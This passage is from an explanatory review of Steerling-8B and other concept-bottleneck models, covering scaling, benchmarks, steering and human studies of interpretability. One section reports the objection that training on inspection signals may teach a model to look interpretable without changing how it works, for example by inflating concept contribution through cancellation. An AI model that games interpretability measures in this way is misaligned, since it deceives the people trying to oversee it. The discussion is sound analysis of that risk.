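Even a good forecast would not show how much the concepts worsen performance, because it predicts how well a large model with concepts will do, not how well the same model would have done without them. The fits for ordinary diffusion models are too uncertain to provide that comparison. Their estimated loss with unlimited computation is 2.66, which would put Steerling-8B within 0.06 of the best possible result, but the interval for that estimate extends down to 1.95, so the concepts could still be raising the loss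 by a large amount.

### Computation and labels

The module adds little computation to a large model if the list of concepts stays the same. Each known concept needs two lists of numbers, one for calculating its score and one for its embedding, and both get longer as the network gets wider. The backbone's parameter count grows with the square of its width and with its number of layers, so the module's share of the parameters falls from 89% in the smallest model to about 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect it to be below 1% in the largest models.

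But they also hope to increase the number of concepts to millions. In a network as wide as Steerling-8B, a million known concepts in their present form would need 2 × 4,096 × 1,000,000 numbers, or about 8.2 billion, making the module as large as the rest of the model. A more compact design could reduce this, as the shared directions do for the unknown concepts, but it would limit what the concepts can express.

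The comparison of computing budgets doesn't include the computation used to label the training text. A network uses about two operations per parameter to read a token. The annotator has about 0.6 billion parameters and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens, so labelling took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, a little over 2% of what Steerling-8B used. Later models trained on the same text could reuse the labels.

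### Do the concepts get better too?

Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts themselves improved with scale. As computation increased, the models detected the known concepts more accurately, separated the known and unknown parts more cleanly, relied less on the remainder, and had higher alignment scores. The trends were noisy, with computation alone explaining between 49% and 75% of the variation, depending on the measure and the kind of model.

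Steerling-8B's results were mixed compared with the forecasts. The known and unknown parts were less correlated than expected, but the alignment score was 3.77 instead of the forecast 3.87. The concept module contributed 87.6% of the prediction instead of the forecast 91.5%. This left 12.4% for the remainder, almost 50% more than the forecast 8.5%.

The concept loss matched its forecast of 0.002, but this is weak evidence because the loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage contained ten of them, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 10/33,732, would have a loss of about 0.003. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' post announcing the model, reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, where chance is 50%.

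### How good is Steerling-8B?

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover common sense, general knowledge, science and mathematics, and GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems in words:

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
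| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Madsen and colleagues report that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation and that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of their average score. That is a respectable result for a model with almost 34,000 named concepts. But it leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only when GSM8K is included, and is slightly behind both without it.

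These scores can't isolate the accuracy lost by using concepts, because the models also differ in training data and methods. Steerling-8B scored 14.0 on GSM8K after its main training run and 44.4 after mid-training, which had more mathematics in its data. That gain alone adds 4.3 points to the seven-benchmark average, more than Steerling-8B's lead over either of the weaker models.

Training methods had similarly large effects. Late in the main run, the program hid up to 80% of the tokens on average, and scores on the general knowledge test MMLU fell. Two short continuations of the run then differed only in how many tokens they hid. The one that hid fewer scored 41.6 on MMLU, and the other scored 28.0. Neither effect comes from named concepts, but each is large enough to obscure a drop of several points caused by the concepts, or to be mistaken for one.

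LLaDA is the closest comparison, since it is also a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. It scored ten points higher, but it used at least twice as much computation and different data.

The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. On six benchmarks, the tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, ahead of LLaMA2 at 27.9 but behind DeepSeek at 37.4 and three others at 51.7 to 55.4. The developers of these models also used different tuning data, so the wider gap doesn't show that concepts make instruction tuning harder. A second eight-billion-parameter model, trained the same way on the same data but without a concept module, would be a much better test, though it would cost nearly as much to train as the first.

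### What the remainder changes

The scaling study also has a limitation that comes from the design itself. The remainder is defined as ε = h − k̂ − û, so adding the parts back together gives

k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

When the finished model is in use, its output layer receives the same hidden state it would receive without the concept module, so removing the module would not change any prediction. The concepts constrain the model only during training, when the concept loss shapes the hidden state and the program sometimes deletes part of the remainder or substitutes the correct labels.

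The study therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by training a model alongside its concepts, not how much is lost by predicting from concepts alone. On the bird photographs used by Koh and colleagues, a network that learned the concepts only as a side task was clearly more accurate than a bottleneck model that predicted only from them.

Madsen and colleagues tested the stricter version at one size, using a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone and no remainder. Its predictions therefore came entirely from its known and unknown concepts. In this experiment, the score for choosing sensible sentence endings fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing among the four options would score 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its margin above guessing. Its loss on ordinary text was also higher throughout training.

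The researchers kept the remainder because of this result and because they didn't know how the cost would change in larger models. It is therefore still unknown whether the cost grows with size in models that predict from concepts alone, even when unnamed concepts are allowed.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison by Ismail and colleagues. They described a design without a remainder, yet their concept models performed almost as well as ordinary ones. One possible explanation is that the later design's compact embedding table confines the unknown concepts to 256 directions, which leaves more for a remainder to supply.

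Removing the remainder after training seems to do less harm. Guide Labs reports that deleting it from the trained Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Dropout had prepared the model for this by deleting parts of the remainder during training. So the remainder may matter more while a model is learning than afterwards. The small effect is the best evidence that the concept module provides most of what those benchmarks require, but the module also includes the unknown concepts.

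### What 87.6% means

Madsen and colleagues call the concept module's share of a prediction its concept contribution. They calculate it for each predicted token and average the results:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)

Each term is the absolute value of the part's total contribution to the token's logit. Steerling-8B's figure was 0.851 after the main run, 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning.

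Ignoring the signs can make the concept contribution misleading. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1. The concept contribution is (5 + 5) / (5 + 5 + 1), or 91%. But the known and unknown parts cancel, so the logit of 1 comes entirely from the remainder.

Cancellation like this is plausible because the reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to equal h minus the correct known part. If the known concepts add something the hidden state doesn't contain, the unknown concepts learn to subtract it. The independence loss works against this, because two parts that regularly cancel are strongly correlated. However, the measured dependence between the parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, and concept contribution also rose. More cancellation would produce this pattern, although Madsen and colleagues suggest that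 concepts may simply behave differently in conversations.

Concepts can also make up a high share of a token's logit without affecting whether the model prefers it to another token. Suppose the concepts add 8 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog", while the remainder adds 2 to "cat" and 1 to "dog". The concepts make up 80% of the logit for "cat", but the model prefers "cat" to "dog" only because of the remainder.

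The share even depends on design choices that hardly affect performance. In one test, giving every unknown concept its own embedding raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90 with no change in performance. The hidden state always equals the sum of the three parts, so a different design can shift some of it from the remainder to the unknown concepts without improving the predictions.

Concept contribution also does not measure how much of the prediction comes from named concepts. The unknown concepts start without names, but Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how they can be named after training. An analyst lists the tokens that a concept promotes most and looks for a common theme. Guide Labs used this method to find concepts for British spellings, numbers written as words, and the word "you" in six languages.

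The names of the unknown concepts seem less reliable than those of the known ones. On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, most unknown concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30 and most known ones around 0.35 to 0.45, but a language model rated the two groups as about equally clear and useful. The method also describes only how a concept affects the output. A concept that promotes British spellings might respond to British texts, to formal writing, or to a particular publisher, and the list of tokens it promotes would be the same in each case.

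A stricter test would treat the unknown concepts and the remainder together as one side-channel and calculate Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score. The score would measure how much the model depends on anything other than its 33,732 named concepts, and cancellation could not inflate it.

### The objection to training for interpretability

*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the training method itself, describing it as an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique". The phrase refers to training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it, which is risky because the model may learn to produce reassuring signals without changing how it works. Steerling-8B is trained to make its concept scores agree with the labels, and the post argues that this could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

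Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs answer by pointing out that, in their architecture, every logit is a linear function of the concept scores. The model multiplies each score by an embedding and adds the result to the state from which it predicts, so anyone can calculate in advance how much changing a score will change each logit. A separate detector, by contrast, could output "medicine" even if the network didn't use that concept.

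This answers part of the objection, because the concepts do affect the output, provided that the remainder keeps its value when someone edits a score. But the architecture explains only the last step. No one can read how the backbone determines that a text is about medicine, and Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that the names are right, because the arithmetic is just as exact when a score carries information beyond its named concept.

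The objection is strongest where the training rewards what the researchers measure. The concept loss, which training minimizes, is also one of their measures of interpretability. The reconstruction loss and the dropout both push concept contribution up, and the model can raise it through cancellation. The test data for the concept loss also come from the same labelling system as the training data. If the annotator regularly labels texts about hospitals as "medicine" even when they concern building costs, Steerling-8B will learn the same mistake and the test will count it as correct.

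The alignment score is better evidence because the main training run didn't reward it directly. None of the four losses requires the "medicine" embedding to promote words such as "doctor", yet the average score reached 3.73 out of 5. Mid-training included short phases that rewarded the model for producing words typical of a concept, to make it easier to steer, but the score rose only to 3.77. Most of the match between concept names and the words they promote therefore developed without being rewarded directly.

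## Do the sums predict the effect of changes, and do they help people?

In the Guide Labs post *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) concludes from Steerling-8B's linear design that people can change the model's concept scores "with predictable effects". Simple arithmetic is enough to predict the effect of a change at the final layer, but the effects of changes earlier in the network or to the input are much harder to predict.

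### Changing a score and changing the photograph

In the bird classifier, setting "yellow breast" to 0 at the final layer lowers the "warbler" logit by 1.8, because nothing else in the sum moves. Now suppose someone repaints the breast grey in the photograph instead. The backbone then calculates every score again from the new pixels. It learned from photographs in which yellow breasts and thin beaks often appeared together, so the beak score may fall as well, and the remainder may also change:

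| Part | Original | Score set to 0 | Breast repainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | +1.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Thin beak | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Webbed feet | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Bias | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Remainder | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| **Logit** | **2.5** | **0.7** | **−0.2** |

The parts add up exactly in all three columns. In general,

change in logit = sum of (weight × change in score) + change in remainder

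An analyst knows the weights in advance but can't tell from the original sum how far the other scores will move. To find out, the analyst has to run the network on the new photograph. The same is true of a change in a middle layer, because the later layers recalculate everything that depends on it.

*Measuring What Matters* also distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from editing the input to add or remove the concept. The blurring tests by Saralajew and colleagues edited the input in this way. In one model, blurring often changed the predicted species but barely changed the concept scores.

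### Correcting the concepts

A predictable change in the logit may not make the prediction more accurate. To test whether corrections improve accuracy, Koh and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, had a program replace predicted concepts with their true values and recompute the output. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The program corrected the concepts in a fixed order that the researchers had worked out on separate X-rays.

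The benefit of corrections depended on the training method. With no corrections, the independently trained model was slightly worse than the others, but with all ten concepts corrected it was the best. Its final stage had learned from true concept values, which corrections supply. In a jointly trained model whose training put very little weight on the concepts, corrections slightly increased the error.

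Corrections also helped less when the final stage was a single linear layer than when it was a small network, although the two were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. The result is awkward for named sums, because the linear layer makes the contributions readable.

On the bird photographs, the program corrected related concepts together, such as all the possible wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially only after it had corrected several groups. One reason is that it chose the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird shown. Another difficulty is that the joint model's final layer uses raw scores, which have no natural value for "true" or "false", so the researchers substituted a very high or very low score from the training data. A joint model that used probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to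 corrections but was less accurate without them.

Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, since the program makes no mistakes and all birds of a species share the same concept values. The shared values matter a great deal, because they mean each "correction" also gives the model information about the bird's species.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) corrects scores by adding a moderate amount to the score of every concept labelled as present, rather than overwriting it. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 87.1% and on birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. In every 100 bird photographs, the change fixed about 14 wrong predictions but spoiled about eight right ones. When the edits in a control test did not match the concepts' meanings, accuracy on birds fell to 53.5%, so the improvement depended on changing the right scores.

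### When a correction makes things worse

A correction can make a prediction worse even if the names and weights are right. Suppose the bird classifier scores "yellow breast" 0.3 too high, which adds 0.6 too much to the logit, and "webbed feet" 0.2 too high, which subtracts 0.6 too much. The two errors cancel. If a person notices and corrects only the "webbed feet" score, the logit becomes 0.6 too high.

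Leakage is another cause, because overwriting a score also erases any extra information the final layer was using. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses this by training each yes-or-no concept's score to stay close to 3 for "present" or −3 for "absent". A correction then sets the score to a value the final layer has often received, and erases little extra information. With the strongest version of this constraint, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds. On images of simple objects, where the concepts left out information needed to recognise the shape, it fell from 99.9% to 24.9%.

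Whether corrections help can depend on the model's design. *SL-CBM* (2026), which trains concepts to depend on the relevant part of the image, replaced up to 110 predicted concepts with true values on the bird photographs. Its own model improved, but the two earlier designs it tested, including a post-hoc bottleneck, got worse. Galliamov and colleagues found that models trained with their information penalty improved steadily with each corrected group of concepts. Hard bottlenecks, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept, started with much lower accuracy and improved slowly at first, but became accurate once most of the concepts were correct.

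*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also tested the effect of deliberately wrong concept values. A model that uses its concepts should improve with correct values and get worse with wrong ones. Concept embedding models gained less from correct values than the paper's own design did, and lost less from wrong ones, which suggests that part of their prediction bypasses the concepts. A model that benefits more from an expert's corrections is therefore also harmed more by a user's mistakes.

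### Steering Steerling-8B

People may want to change the topic or tone of a language model's text rather than correct a score. Madsen and colleagues do this by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state while Steerling-8B generates text. They add it at every layer from a chosen one onwards, so later layers transform it before it reaches the concept module. They use the final-layer sum only to set the strength. If one unit of a direction raises the logit of the token it affects most by 0.5, and the target increase is 10, they add 20 units. The actual effect can differ, and each word the model writes also influences the rest of the text.

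Even at the final layer, where the sums predict a change's effect exactly, that effect can be unwanted. Subtracting a concept's contributions from the logits lowers the scores of tokens the concept favours but raises the scores of those it disfavours. When the researchers suppressed "academic and commercial publishing" by this method, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only the positive contributions.

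Nguyen reports the first steering test, which used 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Another language model gave every text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

Madsen and colleagues later compared steering with simply putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. They used 72 random concepts and a late checkpoint from the main training run. The last row gives the result after mid-training, which included practice in steering:

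| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering produced the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. For about a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, scores stayed near zero at every steering strength, even while the program was adding their directions to the hidden state. The researchers say this is because training included no such additions, so the model had not learned to respond to them.

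They therefore inserted four short steering phases early in mid-training. In these phases, the program added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed the concept, and rewarded the model for scoring the concept highly there and for favouring words typical of it.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the steering phases from that of the extra training. Without these phases, ten billion tokens of further training raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208 and the quality score from 0.972 to 0.989. With them, the scores were 1.244 and 1.139, and performance on general benchmarks was almost unchanged. Most of the rise in the concept score therefore came from ordinary training, and the steering phases mainly improved the quality of the text.

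After the full mid-training run, steering almost matched the earlier result for prompting, but better training may have improved prompting too. The harmonic mean in the table combines averages over all texts, so it can be high even when some texts succeed on only one measure. Calculating it for each text and then averaging gave 0.963.

These tests show that steering often changes what Steerling-8B writes about. They do not show whether the effects of steering are predictable, because they do not compare the predicted change in a logit with the actual change.

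### Do people recognise the names?

A person can use a sum of named concepts only if the names make sense. To test this, Madsen and colleagues listed the words that are unusually common in texts labelled with a given concept. Nine people wrote their own names for lists covering 100 concepts, without seeing the original names. They judged that 55% of the lists clearly formed a recognisable concept and that 17% did not.

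Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in a library catalogue | 2.08 |

The machine-written names did better than the human ones, and the low ratings for the wrong names show that the raters did not accept just any plausible phrase. But the study covered only 34 concepts, 0.1% of the library. It also tested only whether a name fits the texts that the labelling system assigned to it, not whether Steerling-8B's score for the concept responds to the same thing.

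### Predicting the model

Studies test at least three ways explanations might help people: predicting what a model will do, noticing when it is wrong, and correcting it. An explanation can help with one without helping with the others.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the main design, people saw details of New York apartments and guessed what price a model would predict. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Only some people could see the weights, but everyone saw the same predictions. The sum matched the model's predictions exactly and the feature names were certainly right, so the experiments isolate what people can do with a good explanation.

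People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none, probably because there was too much information to use.

Concepts in photographs add another difficulty, because people first have to recognise them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, showed 125 crowd workers either weighted sums of 8, 16 or 32 concepts or, for comparison, example images for each label. Those who saw concepts marked which ones were present in a photograph, and a program calculated the score of four possible labels from their answers:

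| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's label predicted | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 12 seconds |

The researchers used only photographs for which the sum gave the model's label when the concepts were correct. Participants' mistakes in recognizing concepts removed most of the advantage over example images. Results also varied widely between participants, and the differences in prediction were small by comparison.

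The workers could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts and saw that longer ones were more often correct. Even so, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32. Steerling-8B allows up to 160 for a single token, so a reader would need a much shorter selection, and the omitted concepts could together have a large effect on the prediction.

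### Noticing its mistakes

Understanding a model better did not help people notice when it was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

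The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the strange layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated each price themselves before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who had seen the weights in the first two experiments. In a fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. So the effect of an explanation depends on when people see it and what else is brought to their attention.

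Showing people the two-feature model's weights did not make them follow it more closely on ordinary apartments either, although on average they would have done better by accepting its predictions.

More recent results are somewhat more favourable. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people on two tasks. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. The model used six concepts, which the screen showed as detected or not detected. These are the shares of items that people classified correctly:

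| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts did not produce a statistically significant overall improvement over showing only the label in either task. But it did help them catch the model's mistakes on the emails. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly 68% of the time with fixed concepts, compared with 55% with only the label. The sparrow task showed no significant difference of this kind.

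The contrast with the apartment study may arise because a person can check a detected concept, such as a request to reply, directly against the email. A list of weights doesn't show that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom.

### Correcting it by hand

In most correction experiments with bottleneck models, a program that knows the true concept values makes the corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people made them. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs, and 104 other people played Blackjack with advice from a model. Some participants could edit concepts with sliders, and the model updated its advice immediately. Both models combined their concepts with a small network instead of a weighted sum.

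The edits usually made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the accuracy of the models' predictions. The exception was a Blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made unreliable by changing the look of some cards. Only 14 of the 93 edits to the skin model changed its diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models often did not weigh the concepts the way people expected.

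Editing did not significantly improve people's own accuracy either. Doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, versus 78.0% for those who did not, but twelve participants are too few to detect a modest effect. In Blackjack, people played better when they could see the concepts, but being able to edit them added no significant benefit. Being able to edit did make people agree with the model more often, which the researchers warn can mean trusting it too much.

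The larger study by Bogani and colleagues suggests that editing works best when concepts are easy to judge. On sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the right ones. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they made an edit, compared with 79% when they didn't. On emails, where a concept such as "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and editing made no significant difference to accuracy.

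About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows from 83% to 86%, which is barely significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). People who chose to edit may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding non-editors did not improve the email results. In both tasks, active editors were also less inclined than people who saw only the label to agree that the model could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes.
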